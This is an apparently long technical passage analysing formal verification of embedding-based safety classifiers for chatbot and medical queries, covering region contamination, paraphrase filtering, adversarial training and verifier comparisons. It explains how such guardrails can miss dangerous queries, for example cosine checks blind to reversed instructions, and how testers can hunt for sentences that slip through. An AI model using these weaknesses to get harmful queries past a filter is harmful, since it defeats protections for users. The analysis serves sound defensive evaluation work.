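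These limits apply only to sentences like the ones tested. The unwanted medical test sentences are variants of non-medical Reddit queries, most of which are probably easy to tell from medical ones. Non-medical questions full of medical words might give a different result.

### A proof hides part of the contamination

A box cannot be proved if it contains an unwanted sentence that the classifier labels correctly, so the only unwanted sentences in proved boxes are ones the classifier gets wrong. This selection partly explains the boxes' low contamination, which is therefore weak evidence of how well the encoder separates the two classes.

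The article does not give the contamination of all 3,400 boxes, which would also be useful to know. Contamination in the unproved boxes would explain some of the failed proofs and identify boxes that the developer should change rather than send to a stronger verifier.

Some of the contamination may also come from doubtful labels. Casadio and colleagues point out that the chatbot dataset labels the scrambled sentence "are robot you you a" as not calling for disclosure, although their own word-order edits turn genuine robot questions into very similar strings. Another contaminating sentence is a rewording of a question that ends "does that make you a computer or an actual human?", which the dataset also labels as not calling for disclosure. It is hard to count the presence of such sentences in a box as an error.

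### People checked 290 rewordings

To find out how often rewordings keep their label, Casadio and colleagues asked two annotators to judge 290 pairs of an original sentence and a rewording. For each dataset, the sample contained ten pairs for each kind of character or word edit and 50 Vicuna rewordings.

The annotators rated similarity of meaning from 1 to 4 and grammar from 1 to 3. They also judged whether the label was still correct, answering "yes", "no" or "unsure". Each cell below gives the two annotators' results for this last question.

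| Rewordings | Label still correct | Label incorrect | Unsure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, character and word edits | 88%, 85% | 1%, 5% | 11%, 10% |
| Chatbot, Vicuna | 78%, 70% | 20%, 24% | 2%, 6% |
| Medical, character and word edits | 90%, 97.5% | 0%, 0% | 10%, 2.5% |
| Medical, Vicuna | 88%, 74% | 4%, 0% | 8%, 26% |

People judged that only 70–78% of Vicuna's chatbot rewordings kept their label. In a sample of only 50, an observed rate of 20% is consistent with a true rate of about 10% to 34%.

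The annotators often disagreed about individual pairs. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 for perfect agreement and near 0 when ratings of the same item are unrelated, was 0.29 for label consistency and 0.43 for grammar. Agreement on meaning was moderate. Part of the disagreement on grammar arose because one annotator treated spelling mistakes as bad grammar and the other did not.

The 0.29 is hard to interpret, partly because this statistic treats answer codes as quantities. The codes were 1 for "yes", 2 for "no" and 3 for "unsure", so if the researchers used them directly, a disagreement between "yes" and "unsure" counted as larger than one between "yes" and "no". The statistic also tends to be low when nearly all items get the same answer, even if the raters usually agree. Still, if two people can't agree on which questions call for disclosure, they can't give a verifier an exact specification.

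Medical rewordings went wrong in other ways. Asked to rephrase "Hair loss!", Vicuna produced "Thou art bereft of thy tresses!" When rewording a question about headaches after not eating enough, it added low blood sugar as the cause. Both are still arguably medical queries, so a box for this classifier can include them, but a patient is unlikely to write the first. The added diagnosis could mislead a system that grades medical queries by risk.

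A larger study, *Say It Another Way* (Chataigner, Ma and colleagues, 2025), also found uneven quality among the five candidate paraphrases for each sentence. People assessed 4,452 paraphrases by GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.1, both much stronger models than Vicuna. The models were told to make specific changes, such as changing only the prepositions. The annotators judged whether each paraphrase followed the instruction and sounded natural, as well as whether it kept the meaning, so a rejected paraphrase may still have the right label.

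### Embedding error misses bad rewordings

The set $U$ contains only rewordings of sentences from the other class. "Do you take pleasure in having a conversation with someone?" is a rewording of a robot question, so the method treats it as one and leaves it out of $U$. Containing it does not make a box count as contaminated.

The same sentence also raises the coverage figure, because it counts as a wanted rewording. If the annotators' rates hold for the whole chatbot set, about 6–10% of its 44,013 test rewordings should have a different label. Each one that falls inside a proved box adds to verified coverage, even though the classifier is guaranteed to mislabel it.

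A rough calculation suggests that far more than 0.09% of the boxes contain such sentences. The researchers had about four Vicuna rewordings per chatbot sentence. If 20–24% of these rewordings have the wrong label, and errors are independent, then 59–67% of the boxes contain at least one wrongly labelled rewording. Errors probably cluster, because some sentences are harder to rephrase than others. In the extreme case, where each sentence's rewordings are either all wrong or all right, the share would be 20–24%.

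These estimates are for all boxes, before filtering. Proved boxes may contain fewer bad rewordings, since a proof succeeds only if the classifier mislabels every bad rewording in the box. Training the classifier on the boxes weakens that protection, because the classifier learns to mislabel the bad rewordings inside them.

### Filtering by cosine similarity

Casadio and colleagues tried to remove bad rewordings automatically. They kept a rewording only if its cosine similarity to the original exceeded 0.6, then built new boxes from the remaining sentences. The table gives the share of rewordings that the filter removed with each encoder.

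| Dataset and encoder | Character edits | Word edits | Vicuna |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Sentence-BERT | 12.2% | 0.8% | 33.0% |
| Chatbot, Sentence-GPT 1.3B | 1.9% | 1.3% | 20.8% |
| Chatbot, Sentence-GPT 2.7B | 2.0% | 1.3% | 18.0% |
| Medical, Sentence-BERT | 3.9% | 0.4% | 7.9% |
| Medical, Sentence-GPT 1.3B | 0.6% | 0.4% | 9.3% |
| Medical, Sentence-GPT 2.7B | 0.7% | 0.3% | 7.4% |

The filter removed the most sentences from Vicuna's chatbot rewordings, which annotators also judged most often to have the wrong label. But the researchers don't report whether the filter removed the same sentences that the annotators rejected. They could check by computing the cosine for each of the 290 pairs.

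With Sentence-BERT, about three in ten of the chatbot rewordings that the filter removed were character edits. Users often make such typos, and a missing letter rarely changes what they are asking, so the filter discarded many sentences that a region should contain.

A cosine above 0.6 is also weak evidence that a sentence kept its meaning. Frias tested a deployed check for changed instructions that raises an alarm if the cosine drops below 0.60. With its original encoder, the check missed all 56 changes of meaning. Changing "withhold the study drug" to "administer the study drug" left the cosine at 0.96, and no altered instruction scored below 0.83. Frias used a different encoder and kind of text, and many of these changes would not affect a topic label. But a classifier for safe and unsafe medical instructions would need to tell such sentences apart.

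The filter has a more basic limitation when it uses the same encoder that builds the boxes. For embeddings of length one, a cosine above 0.6 means a distance below about 0.89, so the filter only limits how far the points that define the box can be from the original. If the encoder places a sentence with another label too close to the original, that sentence passes. A different encoder would make the check less circular, although the two encoders may share the same weakness.

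Filters that combine several measures also pass paraphrases that people reject. Chataigner and colleagues tested rules that combined similarity scores with checks on the type of edit and on naturalness. Among paraphrases that passed the rules, people accepted 93% of changes to a formal style, but only 67% of synonym replacements and 43% of changes between active and passive voice.

In the chatbot data, filtering raised the verification rate from 15.92% to 21.89% and verified coverage from 19.00% to 21.65%. The gains in the medical data were smaller, about three percentage points for verification rate and half a point for coverage. The researchers also retrained the classifier on the filtered boxes, so smaller boxes may not account for the whole gain. The test rewordings were probably the ones used to build the original boxes, so the coverage figures are weak evidence of coverage for new rewordings.

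The measured number of contaminated chatbot boxes rose from 1 to 3, and the number of unwanted rewordings inside them rose from 72 to 101. This may be due to chance or to proving about 200 more boxes. Filtering may still have reduced the number of bad rewordings, but the embedding error does not measure that.

One of the filter's results looks like a data fault. All three encoders rejected about 87% of the word edits in the other class of chatbot sentences, but less than 2% in every other group. Dropping or moving a word is unlikely to have such a different effect in one class. A mismatch between originals and rewordings would explain it. These edits make up 43% of the unwanted chatbot test sentences, so a fault in the sentences themselves would matter for the contamination results.

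### Which mistakes a developer can afford

The harm from contamination depends on what the system does with the label. In the chatbot case, a proved region for questions that call for disclosure may contain "Are you a chump?". The user is then told unnecessarily that the system is a chatbot, which is a small nuisance. A region for medical queries may contain a harmless question that the chatbot then refuses to answer.

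Suppose a region for "safe" queries contains "Is it safe to take these painkillers with a glass of wine?" The certificate then guarantees that the classifier will let this question through to the language model. Casadio and colleagues therefore verify only the class that the filter should catch. Inside a proved region for that class, the classifier cannot miss a dangerous query, though it may stop harmless ones.

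A simple calculation shows how much this affects the tolerable size. Suppose that enlarging a region adds $w$ wanted and $v$ unwanted messages a month, that the region decides how the system treats them, and that it would otherwise treat them the opposite way. Handling a wanted message correctly is worth $b$, and mishandling an unwanted one costs $c$. The larger region is better if

$$bw>cv,\qquad\text{that is,}\qquad \frac{v}{w}<\frac{b}{c}.$$

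If missing a dangerous query is 100 times as bad as refusing a safe one, a region for dangerous queries can include up to 100 safe queries for each additional dangerous one, while a region for safe queries can include at most one dangerous query for every 100 additional safe ones. These acceptable ratios of unwanted to wanted queries differ by a factor of 10,000, so a developer should not use the same size rule for both classes.

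Needless refusals can still add up when dangerous queries are rare. Suppose 100 of 100,000 messages ask whether the chatbot is human. With the best chatbot result, the proved boxes would cover about 22 of them. If 0.25% of the other messages also fell inside, the chatbot would make about 250 unnecessary disclosures. The real number would probably be much lower, because many of the test sentences resemble robot questions more closely than ordinary messages do. The problem can be much worse for broader regions. The GPT-2 box of Kezins and colleagues contained 44 of 100 benign prompts.

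Most needless disclosures would come from outside the proved boxes. The precision and recall that Casadio and colleagues report imply that the classifier with ordinary training flagged about 4% of the held-out questions that did not call for disclosure, and that the one trained on filtered boxes flagged about 17%. A low embedding error does not show that these mistakes are rare.

A proof by itself does not change any labels. Contamination causes harm when the developer trains the classifier to give the whole region the same label, uses membership in the region to override the classifier, or drops other safeguards because a certificate exists.

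### Searching for unwanted sentences

Checking whether a known sentence falls inside a box is easy, but finding sentences worth checking is hard. For proved boxes, a tester can first run the classifier on a large collection of other-class sentences and check only the ones it mislabels, since no others can be inside.

The sentences that narrowly miss a box are good starting points for a further search. For an embedding $x$, the largest amount by which it exceeds any limit is

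$$\max_j\ \max(l_j-x_j,\ x_j-u_j,\ 0).$$

A value of zero means that the sentence is inside. The tester can reword the sentences with the smallest positive values, embed the results and repeat. People then need to confirm that each sentence found inside belongs to the other class, because rewording may have changed its label.

Random sentences from the other class are too easy a test. Frias recommends test pairs that vary the wording and the correct decision separately. For "Are you a robot?", a tester could use the following four kinds of sentence:

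| | Similar wording | Different wording |
|---|---|---|
| Calls for disclosure | "Are you a robt?" | "Is there a person typing these replies?" |
| Does not | "Are you a robot fan?" | "What's the weather like today?" |

Leaving out some of these combinations can badly distort the result. When Frias compared similarly worded reversals with differently worded restatements, every encoder did far worse than guessing, but the best ranked up to 82% of pairs correctly when wording was held equal.

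The search should include negations only where they change the label. They usually don't for robot questions, but for a classifier that separates symptoms from their absence, a box around "pain when straightening knee" should not contain "no pain when straightening knee". The search should also include changes of quantity and of obligation, such as "must" to "should", because Frias's deployed check handled those worst. Short texts need the most attention, because Koomullil often found that a short question was closer to one with a changed meaning than to a faithful rewording.

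A tester can also generate text from the region. *Label Forensics* (2025) adds random noise to a sentence's embedding, decodes the result into text, and runs the classifier on that text. If the label matches the original often enough, for example in 70% of samples, the method increases the noise. Otherwise, it reduces the noise. It repeats this until it has narrowed down the largest acceptable amount.

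For a contamination search, people would label the decoded sentences instead, since the classifier's answer inside a proved box is already known. The tester should also embed each decoded sentence again, because it may land outside the box. This approach can turn up sentences nobody would have thought to test, but which ones it finds depends on the decoder, so a search that finds none doesn't show that the box contains no unwanted sentences.

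People also need to check the rewordings used to build the boxes. The tester can estimate the error rate by taking a separate random sample from each generator. Mixing Vicuna's sentences with thousands of typos would give an average error rate lower than the rate for free rephrasing. With 100 sentences and a true error rate of 20%, the estimate is accurate to about eight percentage points. At least two people should label each sentence without knowing whether it is inside a box. If they disagree, the tester can choose the label that would do less harm if wrong, just as Casadio and colleagues counted unclear robot questions as calling for disclosure.

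Removing contaminated boxes does little harm if there are only three among 744. But once the boxes that failed a test are gone, the rest are certain to show zero contamination on that same test, so the tester needs new sentences, preferably written by someone else. Results can depend heavily on the author. One of Frias's attempted repairs reached a balanced accuracy of 75% on the project's own examples but 53% on examples from a separate authoring session, where guessing would give 50%.

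## Changing the shape or retraining the classifier

When every cube is either too small to contain paraphrases or too large to prove, a developer can reshape the regions, retrain the classifier or change the verifier. Casadio and colleagues tried all three on the chatbot and medical questions. Each change could raise the share of proved regions by 20 percentage points or more, but coverage improved much less.

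### Building a box around rewordings

A rewording box has sides parallel to the coordinate axes, so it contains a lot of empty space if the rewordings vary along a diagonal. Rotating the axes reduces the empty space. With the embedded sentences as the rows of a matrix $X$, singular value decomposition factors the matrix as

$$X=U\Sigma V^{\top},$$

where the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions, sorted by how far the rows of $X$ extend from the origin along them. The product $XV$ gives each sentence's coordinates along these directions, and the developer takes the limits there. For example, an ordinary box around sentences at (0, 0), (2, 2), (1.1, 0.9) and (0.9, 1.1) measures 2 by 2, an area of 4. Along the rotated axes the box is 2.83 long and 0.28 wide, an area of 0.8.

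If the sentences lie close together but far from the origin, the first direction mostly points from the origin towards the group, which may have little to do with how the sentences differ. Subtracting the sentences' average first would solve this, but Casadio and colleagues do not describe this step.

Having too few sentences is a harder problem. If a box around seven sentences had its own rotation, it would have no width in 23 of the 30 directions, as with the small clusters of toxic prompts. The average volumes in the article are above zero, so the researchers probably computed one rotation from many sentences and used it for all the boxes. A shared rotation can't be fitted to the rewordings of each question, and it may add little because the compression to 30 numbers already aligns the axes with the main directions of variation. The article calls the rotation effective but gives no results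 for unrotated boxes.

Clustering replaces many small boxes with fewer, broader ones. The developer has to choose the number of groups, and each box includes the gaps between the sentences in its group. With 250 groups, a chatbot box held about a dozen different questions. Judging by average volume, its sides were about twice as long as those of a box around seven wordings of one question. ERAN could verify almost none of the clustered boxes.

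Shrinking the box leaves one of its faces nearly touching a removed sentence, which makes a proof almost impossible. A developer could avoid this by placing the face partway between the removed sentence and the nearest wanted one, so that the classifier's answer can change in the gap.

The algorithm also handles the unwanted sentences one at a time, so the cut that loses the fewest wanted sentences at one step may be a poor choice overall. Suppose there are two unwanted sentences. One cut removes the first and loses one wanted sentence, while another removes both and loses two wanted ones. The algorithm makes the first cut, then may still need the second, losing three wanted sentences in total instead of two.

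### Boxes and cubes of similar volume

Casadio and colleagues compared rewording boxes with cubes of ε = 0.05. For the chatbot questions, they built the boxes from word edits. For the medical queries, they built them from altered sentences generated by Polyjuice, a program based on the language model GPT-2.

| Regions | Average volume | Share ERAN proved | Share Marabou proved | Share of rewordings inside |
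|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, cubes | $1.00\times10^{-30}$ | 0% | 1.79% | 38.47% |
| Chatbot, word-edit boxes | $1.28\times10^{-30}$ | 1.80% | 11.69% | 47.67% |
| Medical, cubes | $1.00\times10^{-30}$ | 5.00% | 37.96% | 28.49% |
| Medical, Polyjuice boxes | $2.01\times10^{-28}$ | 50.09% | 61.57% | 28.74% |

On the chatbot data, the boxes did better than the cubes on both measures. On the medical data, Marabou verified many more boxes than cubes, but the boxes covered only 28 more of the 11,209 test rewordings.

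The researchers conclude that a region's shape and volume both affect whether it can be proved. Their results for other boxes support this. Medical boxes built by inserting letters are on average about 22,000 times smaller in volume than the Polyjuice boxes, yet Marabou proved only 3 percentage points more of them.

However, regions with the same average volume can differ a lot in typical size. If one box in a hundred has sides 1.5 times as long as the rest, its volume in 30 dimensions is about 190,000 times that of the others, and the average is about 1,900 times the volume of a typical box. Most Polyjuice boxes could therefore be smaller than the cubes, even though their average volume is 200 times the cubes' average. Some of the improvement may come from size after all. Comparing median volumes would help settle this.

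The chatbot boxes' advantage in coverage is also uncertain, because the test set probably repeats some of the word edits that define the boxes. If these repeats make up 27% of the test set, the boxes cover only about 28% of the other rewordings. The cubes don't benefit from this overlap, so they might cover more of those rewordings than the boxes do.

Making regions much larger adds little coverage. The class-wide chatbot box has nearly $10^{20}$ times the average volume of a word-edit box, but it covers only 3 percentage points more of the rewordings than all the word-edit boxes together.

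The article's total volumes also suggest that there were 2,890 chatbot boxes, not the 3,400 it states. That is 85% of 3,400, which is probably the share of questions in the training set. With 2,890 boxes, the highest contamination count would be 3 of about 633 proved boxes (0.5%) rather than 3 of 744 (0.4%).

### Training the classifier on the regions

A developer can also train the classifier to give the right label throughout each region. Adversarial training looks for a point in the region where the classifier does badly and then trains on that point with the correct label. The usual search method, projected gradient descent, repeats the step

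$$x^{(t+1)}=\operatorname{proj}_S\!\left[x^{(t)}+\gamma\odot\operatorname{sign}\!\big(\nabla_x L(x^{(t)},y)\big)\right].$$

Each step moves every coordinate in the direction that increases the loss $L$, which is large when the classifier gives the correct label $y$ a low score. The projection $\operatorname{proj}_S$ then brings the point back into the region $S$. If $S$ is a box, the projection resets any coordinate outside the limits to the nearest limit.

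In the standard method, the step size $\gamma$ is the same for every coordinate. That works for a cube but not for a long, thin box. If the sides are 0.2 and 0.02, a step of 0.05 is a quarter of the long side but more than twice the short one. Casadio and colleagues therefore give each coordinate its own step size, as $\odot$ indicates.

For example, suppose a linear classifier has weights $(2,-1)$ and a bias of −0.2, and the box runs from 0.2 to 0.6 in the first coordinate and from 0.2 to 0.4 in the second. The centre scores 0.3, but the corner at (0.2, 0.4) scores −0.2, so the proof fails. A large training step at that corner might change the weights to $(2.1,-0.8)$ and the bias to 0.3. The worst score in the box is now 0.4, and the proof succeeds. But the score of a sentence of the other class at (0, 0.2) rises from −0.4 to 0.14, so the classifier now mislabels it. In practice, training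 also includes sentences of the other class, which limits this effect but may not prevent it.

The researchers compared adversarial training with data augmentation, which adds the reworded sentences to the training set. The table shows the share of boxes that Marabou proved.

| Training | Chatbot, word-edit boxes | Medical, Polyjuice boxes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 11.69% | 61.57% |
| Added character edits | 13.90% | 49.65% |
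| Added word edits (chatbot) or Polyjuice sentences (medical) | 11.30% | 38.22% |
| Adversarial, in ε = 0.05 cubes | 41.93% | 66.22% |
| Adversarial, in character-edit boxes | 41.93% | 76.58% |
| Adversarial, in the boxes being verified | 45.12% | 82.24% |

Adversarial training helped in every case. Accuracy on held-out sentences fell by only about one percentage point for the two classifiers in the last row.

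Data augmentation made the medical boxes harder to prove. With added character edits, accuracy on the medical training set rose from 96.3% to 99.1%, while accuracy on held-out sentences fell from 94.5% to 93.5%. The classifier may have fitted individual sentences with a more irregular boundary, which would make it misclassify more of the space between them. On the chatbot data, adding character edits raised the share that Marabou proved for every type of rewording box, so Casadio and colleagues' statement that augmentation decreases verifiability doesn't hold for all the chatbot results.

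They also attribute the success of adversarial training mainly to knowledge of the rewordings. The chatbot results barely support this, because training in plain cubes achieved about 90% of the gain from training in the word-edit boxes. Regions of roughly the right size seem to be enough for the chatbot data. For the medical Polyjuice boxes, training in cubes achieved less than a quarter of the gain, so the rewordings clearly helped. But for the medical character-edit boxes, training in cubes worked slightly better than training in the boxes (79.32% against 77.59%).

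Projected gradient descent may miss the worst point, so the verifier still has to check each box after training. Some earlier researchers instead trained classifiers on bounds from interval bound propagation, so that training optimizes the quantity required for a proof. This comparison doesn't include that method.

### Verified coverage before and after training

As before, multiplying the verification rate by the coverage gives a rough estimate of verified coverage, assuming that proved and unproved regions contain the same number of rewordings.

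| Regions | Ordinary training | Adversarial training in the same regions |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, ε = 0.05 cubes | 0.7% | 7.1% |
| Chatbot, word-edit boxes | 5.6% | 21.5% |
| Medical, ε = 0.05 cubes | 10.8% | 17.8% |
| Medical, Polyjuice boxes | 17.7% | 23.6% |

If boxes with more rewordings are harder to prove, the true figures are lower. Overlap between boxes raises them, because a rewording in several boxes needs only one of them to be proved.

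Training doesn't change the boxes, so it can't change their coverage. The Polyjuice boxes cover 28.74% of the medical rewordings, and verified coverage can't exceed that even with a perfect classifier and verifier. Verified coverage is already 23.6%, so there is little room left for improvement. For the chatbot questions the limit is 47.67%, so better training could still help.

### The cost in precision

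A classifier that labels every sentence as a robot question would pass verification for regions of any size. A higher verification rate is therefore useful only if the classifier still recognises sentences that are not robot questions.

This became a problem in the researchers' later experiment, with boxes around up to 17 points and two larger encoders. Precision in the table is the share of sentences flagged on the held-out test set that really belong to the positive class, and recall is the share of positive sentences that the classifier flags. (A footnote in the article swaps the two definitions, but the discussion uses the usual ones.)

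| Dataset and encoder | Precision, before and after training | Recall, before and after | Boxes proved, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot, Sentence-BERT | 95.7%, 85.0% | 91.3%, 98.6% | 2.6%, 15.9% |
| Chatbot, Sentence-GPT 1.3B | 96.2%, 63.0% | 87.3%, 99.8% | 0.3%, 11.3% |
| Chatbot, Sentence-GPT 2.7B | 96.7%, 60.2% | 87.3%, 99.8% | 0.4%, 11.6% |
| Medical, Sentence-BERT | 95.2%, 93.4% | 93.3%, 97.4% | 58.7%, 70.6% |
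| Medical, Sentence-GPT 1.3B | 91.9%, 84.4% | 88.1%, 96.3% | 11.0%, 20.2% |
| Medical, Sentence-GPT 2.7B | 93.3%, 86.0% | 89.3%, 96.6% | 13.4%, 24.9% |

With the largest encoder, the trained chatbot classifier comes close to flagging every question. If the two classes are equally common, flagging every question would give a precision of 50%, and the share of other questions that the classifier flags rose from about 3% to 66%. Even so, Marabou could prove only 11.6% of the classifier's boxes.

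According to the article, the boxes for these encoders have volumes 52 to 55 orders of magnitude larger than the Sentence-BERT boxes. In 30 dimensions, this means their sides are about 54 to 68 times as long. But the larger encoders may simply produce larger numbers, so the volumes don't show whether the boxes are large compared with the distances between sentences.

Training also raised recall with Sentence-BERT from 71.9% to 94.7% on reworded versions of the held-out chatbot questions, a benefit that the certificates don't measure. Precision fell from 94.8% to 81.3%. A developer who mainly wants to avoid missing robot questions may find the higher recall more useful than the increase in proved boxes.

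Another option is to repair the weights of a trained model instead of retraining it. Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) note in *WARP* that gradient-based repair often overfits and can't be verified, while earlier methods with guarantees worked only on the final layer or on small networks. They propose a method for the inner layers of transformers. The chatbot classifier, with about 4,200 weights, is small enough that the earlier methods with guarantees might work for it.

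### Different verifiers on the same boxes

Changing the verifier does not reduce precision, because it leaves the classifier unchanged. Casadio and colleagues ran four verifiers on the medical classifier trained in the Polyjuice boxes. The fourth, CORA, is an incomplete verifier that also accepts zonotopes, a more flexible shape than boxes.

| Verifier | Shape | Share proved |
|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | Rotated boxes | 88.41% |
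| Marabou | Rotated boxes | 82.24% |
| ERAN | Rotated boxes | 57.36% |
| CORA | Zonotopes | 55.73% |
| CORA | Rotated boxes | 29.10% |

For the same classifier and boxes, the share proved ranges from 29.10% to 88.41% depending on the verifier. This difference is nearly three times the 21-point gain from adversarial training measured with Marabou. A developer with many unproved boxes should therefore try a better verifier before changing the classifier. In the article's results, α,β-CROWN proves more than Marabou, although one passage states the opposite.

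A zonotope consists of all the points

$$c+\sum_{i=1}^{p}\lambda_i g_i,\qquad -1\le\lambda_i\le1,$$

where $c$ is the centre and the vectors $g_i$ set the directions and lengths of the sides. A box is the special case in which each $g_i$ is parallel to an axis. In two dimensions, three vectors in different directions give a hexagon, which can fit a group of points more closely than a rectangle.

With CORA, zonotopes nearly doubled the share proved. The researchers expect that Marabou and α,β-CROWN would also do better with zonotopes if they supported them. A verifier that accepts only boxes can still check a zonotope if a developer adds a linear layer that computes $c+\sum_i\lambda_i g_i$ in front of the classifier. This works because the layer's inputs, $\lambda_1,\dots,\lambda_p$, form a box.

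But the article doesn't report how many rewordings the zonotopes cover, and a closer fit can reduce coverage. The extreme case is the convex hull, the closest-fitting convex shape. The hull of seven points has at most six dimensions, so in a 30-dimensional space it has zero volume and a new rewording will almost certainly fall outside it. New rewordings can fall in the empty space inside a box, although that space also makes the proof harder.

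Since 2024, the annual verification contest has included boxes of this kind in the safeNLP benchmark, which Casadio and colleagues contributed. In *The Fifth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2024)* (2024), some boxes were hard for most tools. For example, only one tool has a solving time for box 78, which is provable. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), twelve tools have solving times for box 1,046, from 0.09 to 10.9 seconds. The two boxes are different, and the times depend on hardware and start-up, so comparing them doesn't measure progress directly.

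When a box contains a counterexample, the developer has to change the region or the classifier, because even a faster verifier can't prove that box. In the 2025 results from Kaulen and colleagues, for example, tools verified box 316 and found a counterexample in box 317, in both cases within about 1 to 18 seconds.

### Larger boxes are still hard to prove

Casadio and colleagues conclude that it is possible "to overcome this trade-off" between proof and coverage with rewording boxes, robust training, a suitable encoder and filtering by cosine similarity. Compared with cubes and ordinary training, their methods improved both measures on the chatbot data. On the medical data, they greatly improved the verification rate but left coverage almost unchanged.

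Box size still matters after adversarial training. Marabou proved 45.12% of the chatbot boxes that enclosed seven points, but only 15.92% of the larger ones, which enclosed up to 17 points and had sides about 2.4 times as long. Size may not be the only reason, because the larger boxes include Vicuna's rewordings, some of which need a different label.

Training helped very large regions even less. The researchers trained classifiers on each of their larger region types and checked the results with ERAN.

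| Regions | Chatbot: ordinary training, best after adversarial training | Medical: ordinary training, best after adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| Class-wide box | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| 50 cluster boxes | 0%, 0% | 0%, 0% |
| 250 cluster boxes | 0.41%, 0.41% | 4.08%, 6.00% |
| ε = 0.005 cubes | 88.67%, 98.22% | 97.86%, 99.60% |

ERAN's bounds are loose, so it may fail to prove some cluster boxes that a tighter verifier could. On the trained chatbot classifier, it proved 10.75% of the word-edit boxes, while Marabou proved 45.12%. But even a better verifier is unlikely to prove the class-wide box, because the unwanted sentence lies at its face.

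The methods therefore make regions of a given size easier to verify, which allows somewhat larger ones. The trade-off remains because, for any fixed classifier, enlarging a region can't make it easier to verify.

### Ellipsoids from two encoders

A region's shape can also be based on the directions in which paraphrases move an embedding. Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari derive such a region from the two encoders in their attack: a reference encoder that measures closeness in meaning and the classifier's encoder.

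Let the vector $u$ describe a small change to a sentence. To a first approximation, it moves the reference embedding by $J_Pu$ and the classifier's embedding by $J_Mu$, where the matrices $J_P$ and $J_M$ contain the rates of change. If the reference embedding may move by at most $\eta$, the permitted changes form an ellipsoid:

$$u^\top Bu\le\eta^2,\qquad B=J_P^\top J_P.$$

It is long in directions that the reference encoder barely registers. For a linear score with weights $w$, the largest change in the score is

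$$\eta\sqrt{\Sigma_w},\qquad \Sigma_w=w^\top J_MB^{-1}J_M^\top w.$$

The label can change when the budget exceeds $\gamma/\sqrt{\Sigma_w}$, where $\gamma$ is the margin. This critical budget plays the same role as the critical size of a cube.

Suppose two directions of change move the reference embedding at right angles to each other. One unit of the first moves the reference embedding by 1 and the score by 0.2. One unit of the second moves each by 0.1. If an attacker can move the reference embedding by at most 0.5, they can go half a unit in the first direction and change the score by 0.1, or five units in the second and change it by 0.5. The best combination changes it by 0.51, so a sentence with a margin of 0.4 is vulnerable, mostly because of the second direction.

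A ball has to allow for the worst movement in any direction, whether or not it affects the score. That movement is $\eta\sqrt{\lambda^*}$, where $\lambda^*$ is the largest possible value of

$$\frac{u^\top J_M^\top J_Mu}{u^\top Bu}.$$

This number is the largest generalised eigenvalue of the two matrices. The researchers computed it for FinBERT, a classifier of financial sentiment, on 190 sentences that it labelled correctly. They defined the directions of change in two ways, by blending the words of a sentence with other words and by interpolating between real paraphrases. The median ratio of $\lambda^*$ to $\Sigma_w$ was about 110 with the first method and 30 with the second. The square roots of these ratios imply that a ball would typically require a margin about 11 times as large as the ellipsoid does with the first method, and about 5 times as large with the second.

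The critical budget also helped to identify vulnerable sentences. In pairs where only one sentence had a label-changing paraphrase within the median budget, it ranked that sentence as more vulnerable 91% of the time. A developer could use it to decide which sentences to examine first.

The method is less reliable as a guarantee because its formulas are accurate only for small changes. In the word-blending test, the linear approximation worked well up to a budget of about 0.03, but none of the generated paraphrases fell within a budget of about 0.25. Like the smallest cubes, the regions where the method is most accurate contain hardly any sentences.

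Anthony and Salehzadeh Nobari also calculate how dense the candidate paraphrases must be for a failed search to count as evidence of safety. Every point in the ellipsoid of radius $\eta-\delta$ must be within $\delta$ of a candidate. If this holds and no candidate changes the label, the linear model rules out a change for any budget up to $\eta-2\delta$.

The number of candidates needed grows exponentially with the number of directions. To guarantee half the budget, $\delta$ must be $\eta/4$, so the candidates have to cover an ellipsoid of radius $3\eta/4$ with pieces of radius $\eta/4$. In 30 dimensions, comparing volumes shows that this takes at least $3^{30}$ candidates, or about 200 trillion. The paraphrase generator in the FinBERT experiment supplied at most 40 per sentence. At least one of these changed the label for about 39% of the sentences, while the linear model predicted that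 97% were vulnerable. The gap comes partly from the model's overestimates and partly from the sparse search. A short question may not have 200 trillion acceptable paraphrases, in which case no list of real sentences could satisfy the condition.

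## Certificates without a hard-edged region

A developer who finds no region that is both large enough and provable can try to prove something about a probability distribution, a set of sentences or a path through the embedding space instead. The developer can also give up proof and test linguistic rules. Each option avoids some of the problems of boxes but weakens the guarantee or needs a new assumption.

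### A distribution in place of a box

The proof for a box fails if even one corner scores low, however unlikely that corner is. Kezins and colleagues found counterexamples in all their boxes around toxic prompts, so they also tried a Gaussian mixture model. This model describes the embeddings of the known harmful prompts as a blend of bell-shaped clouds, called components. Each component $c$ has a weight $\pi_c$, a centre $\mu_c$ and a covariance matrix $\Sigma_c$, which describes its spread in every direction. The weights add to 1.

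The classifier's last layer computes the sum $w\cdot x+b$ and converts it to a score between 0 and 1. A weighted sum of jointly normal coordinates is also normal, so each component turns into a one-dimensional bell curve with mean $w\cdot\mu_c+b$ and variance $w^\top\Sigma_c w$. A score above the threshold $\tau$ corresponds to a sum above $\ln(\tau/(1-\tau))$. The certified probability is therefore

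$$P=\sum_c \pi_c\left[1-\Phi\!\left(\frac{\ln\frac{\tau}{1-\tau}-(w\cdot\mu_c+b)}{\sqrt{w^\top\Sigma_c w}}\right)\right],$$

where $\Phi(t)$ is the probability that a standard normal variable is below $t$.

For example, suppose the classifier has weights $(2,-1)$, a bias of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.5, so the sum has to exceed zero. One component makes up 70% of the mixture and is centred at $(1,1)$. The other makes up 30% and is centred at $(0.5,\,1.2)$. If the coordinates are independent with variance 0.2, both curves have variance $4\times0.2+0.2=1$. Their means are 1.5 and 0.3, so 93.3% of the first curve and 61.8% of the second lie above zero. The certified probability is $0.7\times93.3\%+0.3\times61.8\%$, or about 84%.

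The table compares the certified probabilities with the classifiers' results on 100 harmful and 100 benign test prompts. The last column follows from the precision the researchers report.

| Classifier | Threshold | Certified probability | Harmful test prompts flagged | Benign test prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.37 | 90% | 85% | 25% |
| GPT-2 | 0.15 | 98% | 100% | 83% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.80 | 80% | 100% | 3% |
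| BERT | 0.48 | 55% | 86% | 6% |
| BERT | 0.13 | 100% | 100% | 59% |

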